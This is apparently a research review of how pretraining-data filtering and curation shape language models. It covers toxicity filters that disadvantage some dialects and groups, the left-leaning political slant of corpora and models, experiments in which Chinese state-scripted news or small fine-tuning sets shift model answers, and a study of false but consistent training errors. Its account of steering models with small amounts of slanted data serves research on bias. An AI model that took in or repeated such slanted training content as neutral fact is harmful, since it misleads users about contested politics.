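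Human judgments also suggest that filters remove text worth keeping. Two annotators working with Stranisci and colleagues would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. However, both were linguistics students, and the researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the rate for ordinary flagged text could be much lower. Mohri and colleagues found that large models can eventually learn more from unfiltered text, which also suggests that filters discard useful pages, though it doesn't show who wrote them.

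### Effects on trained models

None of the audits described so far involved training language models on filtered and unfiltered text to compare how the models treat different groups. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models would perform poorly on text from and about the excluded groups, but did not test this.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that had high Perspective scores. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents. They then measured each model's prediction loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups and on tweets in different dialects.

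Filtering increased the loss for every group, but not equally. The model trained on all of C4 predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for text about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had a lower loss than text about European Americans before filtering (3.46 against 3.68), yet its loss increased the most of any ethnic group tested. Tweets in African American English already had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

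This is good evidence that toxicity filtering can make a model worse at representing particular groups. All four models used text that had already passed C4's blocklist, so the experiment measured only the additional harm from the Perspective filter. The main weakness is that the researchers trained no model on an equally small random sample of C4. A model trained on less text of any kind might get worse at rarer dialects and subjects first.

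Prediction loss also measures only one way a model can be worse for people. Welbl and colleagues had people rate, from 0 to 1, how toxic the models' continuations of tweets were. After prompts in African American English, the average rating fell from 0.11 for the unfiltered model to 0.02 for the most strictly filtered one. After prompts in White-aligned English, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The strictest filter made the model worse at predicting African American English but made its continuations of it less toxic. Each average comes from only 100 continuations.

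Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, examined the quality of generated text instead of prediction loss. They found that detoxified models did worse when the prompt was in African American English or mentioned a minority identity. They studied detoxification techniques in general, so their results support the concern but don't isolate the effect of filtering a pretraining corpus.

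Some evidence on region and income comes from models trained on captioned images. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which keeping only English captions reduced a model's cultural understanding and its performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups. The same filter raised scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have seen only an improvement.

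More recent work on text shows that a filter's bias toward certain topics can carry over to the model. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), models trained on web text chosen by a popular quality classifier predicted computer code less well than models trained on a more varied selection, probably because the classifier had left less code in the corpus. Adding selected code to the filtered text partly corrected the weakness. Developers could try the same remedy for under-represented dialects or regions, but they would first have to find enough suitable text. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested scored transcripts of natural speech in African American Language higher than song lyrics or tweets, but the researchers note that such transcripts are scarce online.

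## Political leaning in web corpora and in the models trained on them

Filters that favour some writers over others could also tilt a corpus politically. The GPT-3 filter, for example, gives higher scores to school newspapers from urban, well-educated counties, which tend to vote Democratic.

Chat models usually lean left when researchers test them. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave eight models from four developers the political compass test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. All eight scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), later studies confirm the leftward tendency but find that earlier questionnaires overstated its size.

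Many researchers assume that this leaning comes from the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by measuring the political content of several corpora and comparing it with the answers of models trained on them.

### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

The researchers chose Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families with public corpora. Olmo 3 was trained first on a broad corpus, Dolma 3, and then on a smaller, more selective mix, Dolmino 3, for the last 10% of pretraining compute. Falcon2 was trained on RefinedWeb and Pythia on The Pile. The researchers also studied two post-training sets for Olmo 3, one of example answers and one of answer pairs for DPO.

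The researchers drew a random sample from each corpus by reservoir sampling, which gives every document an equal chance of selection in a single pass through the data. They sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the others, but used the whole DPO set. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text.

Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, neutral or right. The prompt instructed them to consider partisan wording, policy positions and which sides of an issue the document covered. If one model's label was neutral and the other's was left or right, the document received the left or right label. If one label was left and the other right, the document received Gemma's label. The neutral label covered both centrist documents and those with no political content.

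| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
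| DPO pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Between 94% and 98% of the documents in each dataset were neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, most of all in the post-training sets, although these contained less political text overall. Stereotypes, inclusion and respect were a frequent topic in both post-training sets, so the classifier may have counted some replies as left-leaning because an assistant declined to write something prejudiced.

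### Errors in the count

The classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones. On US news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it often labelled the ones it missed neutral. On a small set of documents from the Dolma corpus, it found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Correcting for these misses alone would raise Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3.

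Errors in the other direction, where the classifier labels a neutral document as left- or right-leaning, are harder to estimate. Because nearly all documents are neutral, even a low rate of these errors matters. If the classifier mistook 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents for left-leaning ones, these mistakes would make up about a quarter of the documents it labeled left-leaning. The classifier assigned a side to 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be much lower for ordinary web pages, but the test on Dolma documents included no neutral ones, so it did not measure this.

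The prompt may also have caused errors, because it listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although that is the tax's official name in the United States. Party names may have caused errors too. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that the party named in a political statement affects how language models classify it, even when the party is close to the centre.

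As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular US news outlets, having classified each outlet's leaning from a sample of its articles. In Dolma 3, 84.6% of the matching documents came from left-leaning outlets, a skew in the same direction as the classifier found. However, 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning, so the share would have been 79% even if every outlet had contributed the same number of documents.

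### Corpus stances and model answers

The researchers measured both the corpora and the models on the same eight policy issues. Four were associated with the left: a larger welfare state, stronger environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. The other four were associated with the right: free markets, spending restraint, law and order, and limits on migration.

For the corpora, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether a document supported or opposed each position. The stance score is

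stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In RefinedWeb, for instance, 2,044 documents supported a liberal society and 641 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.52. On law and order the counts were 705 and 919, for a score of −0.13.

To test the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare. They wrote each statement in six ways, combined each version with 12 prompts and sampled 30 answers for each combination, giving 2,160 answers per statement. Varying the wording matters because it can change a model's answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that replacing one contested term with another reversed the side that open-weight models took in 16.9% of matched pairs.

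Like the corpora, most of the models supported the four left-wing positions and opposed free markets, spending restraint and limits on migration. The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88.

That average covers seven pairings of a model with a dataset, five of which involve versions of Olmo 3. For the pretraining corpora, the correlation was 0.92 for Olmo 3 with Dolma 3, 0.88 for Falcon2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. Each correlation is based on only eight data points, so even Falcon2's has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98.

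A larger problem is that the four pretraining corpora have very similar stances, which correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. Since Olmo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3 at 0.956 with RefinedWeb, the model must correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.76 or more, whichever corpus it learned from. The results are what one would expect if models pick up the political leaning of their training text, but they can't show that a model matches its own corpus in particular rather than a leaning common to most English web text.

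Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They searched five corpora for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the court's decision. Two versions of an earlier Olmo model correlated with their own training corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. But most of the other models also correlated significantly with that corpus, including some that were not trained on it.

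### Whether curation changes the political profile

Ceron and colleagues infer that filtering and curation have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political content. Their main evidence is the correlation of 0.96 between corpora. However, correlation measures whether the stance scores of two corpora follow the same pattern, not whether they are equally strong. Halving every stance score in a corpus would produce scores that correlate perfectly with the originals, even though the corpus would lean only half as far left.

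The strength of the leaning varies across corpora. Right-leaning documents make up 28% of political documents in The Pile and 38% in Dolmino 3. RefinedWeb and The Pile also differ significantly from both Olmo 3 corpora on foreign policy and free markets.

The broad corpus for Olmo 2, the previous version, had 2.75 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.77 for Olmo 3. If the classifier worked equally well on both, one developer's changes to its data between versions lowered the ratio by about a third. The effect of stricter selection differed between the two versions. Olmo 2's selective mix leaned further left than its broad corpus (3.12 compared with 2.75), while Olmo 3's leaned slightly less far left than its broad corpus.

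None of these comparisons isolates the effect of curation, because the corpora also differ in age and sources. A better test would run the classifier on the same pages before and after filtering. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the usual ways of curating English web text leave it leaning left but can change how far left it leans. These comparisons provide little evidence about corpora built from other material, such as scientific papers alone.

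### Model size and post-training

Some differences between models are hard to explain by the corpus alone. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that left-leaning bias increases with the number of parameters. The study suggests training data as a plausible source of the bias, but larger models may simply be more consistent in expressing what they learned.

Post-training also affects political leaning. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their chat versions by having them choose between countries in paired scenarios. They concluded that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, which shifted the model towards the developer's own country or region in six of the seven pairs. On policy, however, Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions. The two findings are compatible because favouring a country is different from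 favouring a policy, such as a welfare state.

Post-training can also hide a leaning without removing it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The post-trained model produced balanced text, but it still had an internal direction that represents partisanship, and signals of a user's party could make its output partisan again. A chat model's neutral answers are therefore weak evidence that its corpus was balanced.

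### Experiments with partisan text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports the first major experiment on this question, which predates today's chat models. The researchers built six corpora of similar size, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit forums. After removing posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, they continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus. They then gave the models the political compass test, whose two scales run from −10 to 10.

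Models generally shifted in the political direction of the text they were trained on. Most strikingly, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

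Feng and colleagues next trained the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same examples for each version. Accuracy at detecting hate speech barely changed overall. Accuracy at detecting misinformation fell from 88.8% for the original model to 86.0% for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts, but was almost the same for the one trained on left-leaning news.

The errors also fell on different groups. The model trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9% at recognising hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0% for the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning Reddit model scored higher, at 86.9% to 85.1%. There were exceptions. For example, the right-leaning Reddit model was the worst of the four at recognising hate speech against men. When detecting misinformation, models were stricter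 towards media from the opposing political side than towards media from their own.

The corpora were similar in size and the starting model was the same, so this is good evidence that partisan text can cause a shift. Like other continued-pretraining experiments, though, it doesn't show how far the ordinary imbalance in a web corpus moves a large model. The researchers also acknowledge criticisms of the political compass test, including its vague statements and unclear scoring.

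Later experiments have used newer models and even smaller datasets. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that two to three dozen training examples can shift a model's political alignment. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. They then tested it on other topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had a language model score its answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The right-leaning set moved the average score by −0.19 and the left-leaning set by +0.17. In Gemma 3, the shifts were smaller (−0.04 and +0.09).

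Some of the training sets contained no explicit politics. Training the model to recommend country music moved it right on other topics, while training it to recommend pop, indie and hip-hop moved it left. This complicates any count of political documents, because the classifier used by Ceron and colleagues would probably label a page about country music neutral even though it might carry a political association.

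Fine-tuning on a few hundred uniform answers is very different from pretraining on trillions of mixed tokens. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning effect fell by about half, and the right-leaning effect remained significant in only two of ten categories. Neither the experiments described here nor the work on government-scripted Chinese news trained a large model from scratch on a corpus whose overall political balance had been changed.

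### What a politically balanced corpus would be

The simplest standard for a politically neutral corpus would be an equal number of left- and right-leaning documents. It is easy to audit and doesn't require a developer to decide which side is right. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for wanting some kind of neutrality: it respects people's freedom to decide for themselves, and reasonable people disagree about politics.

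But whether the counts are equal depends on where the centre lies. Fisher and colleagues argue that there is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because moderate views are political positions too. The centre also differs between countries, and the classifier's prompt defined left and right by the positions of the two main American parties. In the experiment by Graham and colleagues, even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 rightward.

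Equalizing the totals of left- and right-leaning documents would not balance individual issues either. In RefinedWeb, 234 documents supported limits on migration and 280 opposed them, a nearly even split. Counting each right-leaning document 2.27 times would balance the corpus as a whole. But if all the supporting documents were right-leaning and all the opposing ones left-leaning, about 65% of the weighted total on migration would then support limits. By the same calculation, 58% of the weighted total on a liberal society would still support one.

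Accuracy can also conflict with balance. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer might have to add misinformation to represent them equally. Giving a weak position equal space can make it look as credible as a strong one. This objection is more persuasive for factual questions with a political side, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, than for questions of value, such as how much to tax inheritance.

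Public opinion is another standard against which a corpus or model could be compared. In the survey that Xu and colleagues used, 53.6% of respondents agreed with a Supreme Court decision on religious gatherings during the pandemic, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. Most of the models they tested did not correlate significantly with the survey answers. A developer who wanted to match public opinion would have to choose a country and keep up with changing views, and a majority can be wrong about facts.

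The US government's standard for the language models it buys covers the models' outputs and developers' intentions, not the mix of documents they are trained on. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and truthful answers to factual questions, and forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments. The Department of Energy (2026) has told its purchasing staff that agencies must enforce these principles when they buy language models. A model trained on a skewed corpus could meet this standard if its post-training produced even-handed answers.

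These standards reflect different ideas of neutrality, which philosophers have long distinguished. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls argued that neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects can't all be achieved together, and that neutral effects are impossible. A quality filter that ignores politics has a neutral procedure even if it leaves twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Correcting the imbalance would mean treating documents differently because of their politics.

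Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the political make-up of their corpora so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its sources. They do not call for equal balance, partly because giving every opinion an equal chance could extend to defences of Nazism. Left-to-right ratios are useful for tracing behaviour even if nobody agrees on what the ratio should be, provided that developers also publish the classifier's error rates and the figures for each issue.

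## Additional training on Chinese state-coordinated news

A government that controls the press can shape much of what people write about politics, and language models then learn from that text, whereas no single institution produces the political leaning of English web text. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated how this government control affects models in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), which contains five studies on China and one on 37 other countries.

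The researchers define "state-coordinated media" as text that the Chinese state scripts or selects. They used two collections of it, one of 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and one of 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

### Scripted text on ordinary websites

The researchers first looked for this text in CulturaX, a public corpus built from Common Crawl that includes 189 million Chinese documents. A web page often mixes an article with advertisements and other material, so a search for exact copies would miss many cases. They instead compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents:

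similarity = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

Here a_i and b_i are the number of times sequence i appears in the first and second document. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 85.6% of them and the other in 94.8%.

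About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state-coordinated news. The share was higher among documents that named certain leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%, but stayed near the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

*The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a summary from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, reports that state-scripted news is 41 times as common as entries from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site, not copies elsewhere. When the researchers used the same matching method to search for the text of Wikipedia articles, state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common.

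Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or Chinese news site, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article. Some websites must publish government scripts, but the researchers think official phrasing more often spreads across the Chinese internet without a direct order. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA that the same wording spreads through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary pages until it looks like general information.

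This makes it hard to filter state-coordinated text by source. Blocking every known government and news site would leave almost 90% of the matching documents in the corpus. By a rough calculation from the same figures, fewer than 3% of the blocked documents would match a state article. The researchers' list of official sites is probably incomplete, but a longer list would also block more unrelated pages.

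Filtering by wording would catch more state-coordinated news, but a developer would need copies of the scripts, and the filter would also remove pages that quote state media to criticise it. Neither method restores text that censors have deleted, just as removing weak papers from a scientific corpus doesn't add studies that journals never published.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the researchers tested the companies' models for signs of memorisation. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were most characteristic of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first ten words of each. They counted a phrase as memorised if the edit distance between the model's continuation and the real one, in characters, was less than 40% of the length of the longer text.

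The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as large a share as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Many of the phrases were strings of party slogans, which could be easy to complete if they have only one possible ending. The researchers checked this by calculating the entropy of each opening:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the share of occurrences in a CulturaX sample that continue with ending x. An opening with one possible ending has an entropy of 0. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the comparison phrases, so the state phrases were harder to predict, not easier.

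A model could have learned a slogan from any page that repeats it, so the researchers also looked for evidence that the models had seen whole articles. They took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 widely reprinted scripted articles. Between them, the models reproduced 37 different passages, including an announcement of a Chinese interest-rate cut in 2015. Some were formulaic condolence messages that a model might partly guess, but the more specific passages are hard to explain unless the models had seen the articles or copies of them. Messing, another of the researchers, later repeated the phrase test and found that newer models complete the phrases substantially more often.

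### The training experiment

Finding state-coordinated text in a corpus doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. To test this, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had read very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
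- random web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing pages that overlapped with state-coordinated media

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then gave every version, and the original model, the same post-training on 6,706 mostly English examples so that all of them could answer questions.

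The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the original model's answer about half the time.

After 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the further-trained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or random web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so.

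The random web pages control for training on more Chinese text. They also raised favourability, so some of the shift doesn't depend on news or on recognisable state phrasing. The unscripted articles control for the style of Chinese newspapers and, roughly, for the events they covered. The larger effect of scripted news therefore suggests that the scripts matter. One possible reason is their uniform wording, since models learn consistent falsehoods more readily than scattered errors.

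The matching was too coarse to rule out differences in subject matter. The researchers grouped 110 topics into broad categories, such as business and finance, so the scripted articles may still have covered more politically sensitive events. But the unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the gap between the two kinds of news excludes any influence they share and probably understates the overall effect of media control.

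A win rate counts how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much. These two examples, shortened and translated from Chinese, give an idea of the size of the changes after 64,000 examples:

| Extra training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
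| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but the government may influence the results |
| Random web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |

On the first question, only the models trained on news denied that China is an autocracy. On the second, the model trained on random web pages also gave a glowing answer and described a one-party state as a multi-party system. Single answers can mislead, so the result for all 144 questions is better evidence. When GPT-4o rated each answer without comparing it to the original model's, scripted news again had the largest effect.

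Training on scripted news affected answers in Chinese most. Among the other languages tested, the effect was strongest in Japanese and weaker in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted somewhat. Answers about countries other than China changed much less, so the training did not simply make answers more favorable to every government.

The main findings held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Post-training in the language of the questions may therefore hide or undo part of what a model learned from state media. Most commercial developers presumably do far more of such post-training than the researchers did.

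As with other continued-pretraining experiments, the 80% figure does not estimate the effect in a commercial model. The scripted articles made up all the text in the last round of training, whereas matching documents make up 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Llama 2's earlier training had also included little other Chinese text that might offset the articles.

### Answers in Chinese and English

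If a model relies mainly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state media should affect its Chinese answers more than its English ones. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing the original languages.

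For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. This second figure averages over some questions where the Chinese answers were clearly more favourable and others where they were clearly less so.

The researchers then tested more models with a similar set of questions and used language models to judge the answers. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. One would expect this if the models had learned from Chinese state media, which also defends other authoritarian governments.

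Questions from real users gave similar results. The researchers took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of WildChat prompts about Chinese politics, nearly half were requests for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. People may publish some of that writing under their own names, and it could end up in later training corpora.

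Answers about China also vary with the model's developer. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. This could be due to differences in post-training, legal constraints or the corpora.

### Media freedom in 37 countries

The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers, so one country's media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

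Models tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably in the national language than in English. For countries with the most press freedom, responses in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. This relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, but it generally held when they compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. Differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, on which the Claude models often avoided taking a position.

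This evidence is correlational, and the countries differ in much more than press freedom. The six in the freest category are all Nordic or Baltic, while the six in the least free category are India, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Wealth, journalistic traditions and the amount of web text in each language could all affect the answers.

A smaller test of childhood vaccine schedules suggests that other institutions can have a similar influence. Waight and colleagues found that where a country's recommendations differed from the American ones, models were more likely to give the country's own schedule if most speakers of its language lived there. The models still gave the American schedule in at least half of these cases.

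### Other explanations

People writing in Chinese may be more positive about China than people writing in English, even without government scripts. This is probably part of the explanation, given the effect of random web pages in the training experiment. But general sentiment is hard to separate from state influence, because censors remove criticism from the Chinese web and people may repeat official phrases without knowing where they came from.

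The gap between languages could also come from changes to the English answers. Bladon and Bent found that post-training usually shifts a model towards its developer's own country or region. If American developers do most of their post-training in English, that training could make English answers about China more critical while changing Chinese answers less. The checks with Spanish make this a less likely explanation for the 37-country pattern, but they don't test it for China. The comparison also has no neutral baseline, so it can't show whether the Chinese or the English answer is closer to the truth.

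A selective or flattering answer can have a favourable slant without containing a false claim. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia in a test by NPR and the news-rating company NewsGuard. A model could pass such a test and still describe China's elections in official terms.

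Most of the commercial models in the *Nature* paper are now old, but Waight and colleagues have replicated the memorisation, language and 37-country results with newer models on a companion website. They accept that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and argue that the influence of state media best explains all six results together. Their case that state media contributes to the slant is reasonable, but the size of that contribution in commercial models is unknown, because only the training experiment varied the text, and it used small models.

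A developer could remove the difference in answers between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Chinese-speaking users would then get the English answer, including any slant from the English corpus.

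## Random errors and consistent errors in training text

State-scripted news repeats one account in similar words, while most mistakes on the web have little to do with each other. That difference may affect how much a false statement changes a model. According to one hypothesis, models favour true answers because they are easier to compress. One rule covers many true answers, while a model has to learn unrelated mistakes one at a time. If so, a consistent false account would also be easier to compress, and would have the same advantage.

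In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this on small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. The first version, from March 2026, reported strong support for the hypothesis. Krestnikov later found that its main measure was biased and withdrew several claims in the November version. The remaining evidence shows a modest preference for right answers over random errors, but generally no preference for right answers over wrong answers that follow a consistent false rule.

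### The compression hypothesis

Suppose a corpus contains multiplication problems with right answers and one of two kinds of wrong answer:

| Problem | Right answer | Scattered mistakes | One wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 × 6 | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| 7 × 3 | 21 | 22 | 14 |
| 4 × 8 | 32 | 36 | 28 |
| 6 × 7 | 42 | 41 | 36 |
| 9 × 5 | 45 | 51 | 36 |

The answers in the last column come from subtracting one from the second number and then multiplying. For a new problem, 8 × 6, this false rule gives 40, while the true rule gives 48. The next scattered mistake can't be predicted from the earlier ones.

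The minimum description length principle makes this precise. It says that the best theory T of some data D is the one that minimises

L(T) + L(D | T)

where L(T) is the number of bits needed to state the theory and L(D | T) is the number needed to state the data once the theory is known. If every scattered mistake is off by between 1 and 8 in either direction, there are 16 possible errors, and recording which one occurred takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A thousand problems need 4,000 bits. The false rule needs perhaps a few dozen bits, however many problems there are. A learner looking for the shortest description would therefore prefer the true rule to scattered mistakes, but would have no reason to prefer it to a single false rule.

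The principle also implies that adding a second false rule should bring back the preference for the truth. If each wrong answer follows one of N false rules chosen at random, the learner has to record the choice for each of n problems, which takes n × log₂ N bits. With two rules and a thousand problems, that is 1,000 bits.

However, a language model can spread probability over many continuations instead of choosing one theory, and its training loss is lowest when those probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If half the solutions in the corpus are right, a model that fits it perfectly gives right solutions half the probability, whether the errors are random or consistent. Compression can therefore create a preference only where real training falls short of a perfect fit.

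### Corpora and measures

Krestnikov used a program to write problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In the main corpus, each problem appears with both a right and a wrong solution. In a second corpus, each problem appears once, with one or the other. Random errors replace a step with a plausible wrong result, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. Coherent errors apply one false rule to every problem of the same type, such as treating a(b + c) as ab + c. The main models had 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov trained most versions four times from different random starting points.

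The March version relied on pair accuracy, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the right solution than to one wrong solution. This measure is biased when errors can take several forms. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are right and the other half are divided equally among ten errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right solution a probability of 0.50 and each error 0.05. Its pair accuracy is 100% because the right solution is more probable than any single error, even though right and wrong solutions have equal total probability.

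The November version instead compares the right solution with all the errors that the program could have produced:

correct share = P(right) / (P(right) + Σ P(error_j))

In the example, the correct share is 0.50 / (0.50 + 10 × 0.05) = 50%. A higher share means the model gives the correct solution more weight than its frequency in the corpus.

### Results for random and coherent errors

On the main corpus, the 86-million-parameter model had a correct share of 59.0% against random errors. Its pair accuracy was 87.4%, which overstates the preference about fourfold. The smaller models showed no preference on this corpus. On the second corpus, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upwards:

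| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8% against coherent errors on the main corpus. The false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher total probability, so these results don't establish that models are biased toward falsehood. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

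The kind of error made a larger difference when the models had to write solutions themselves. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 70.4% of factoring problems, compared with 38.3% for models trained with coherent errors. On differentiation, the figures were 79.5% and 56.5%. Neither kind of model could do multi-step arithmetic.

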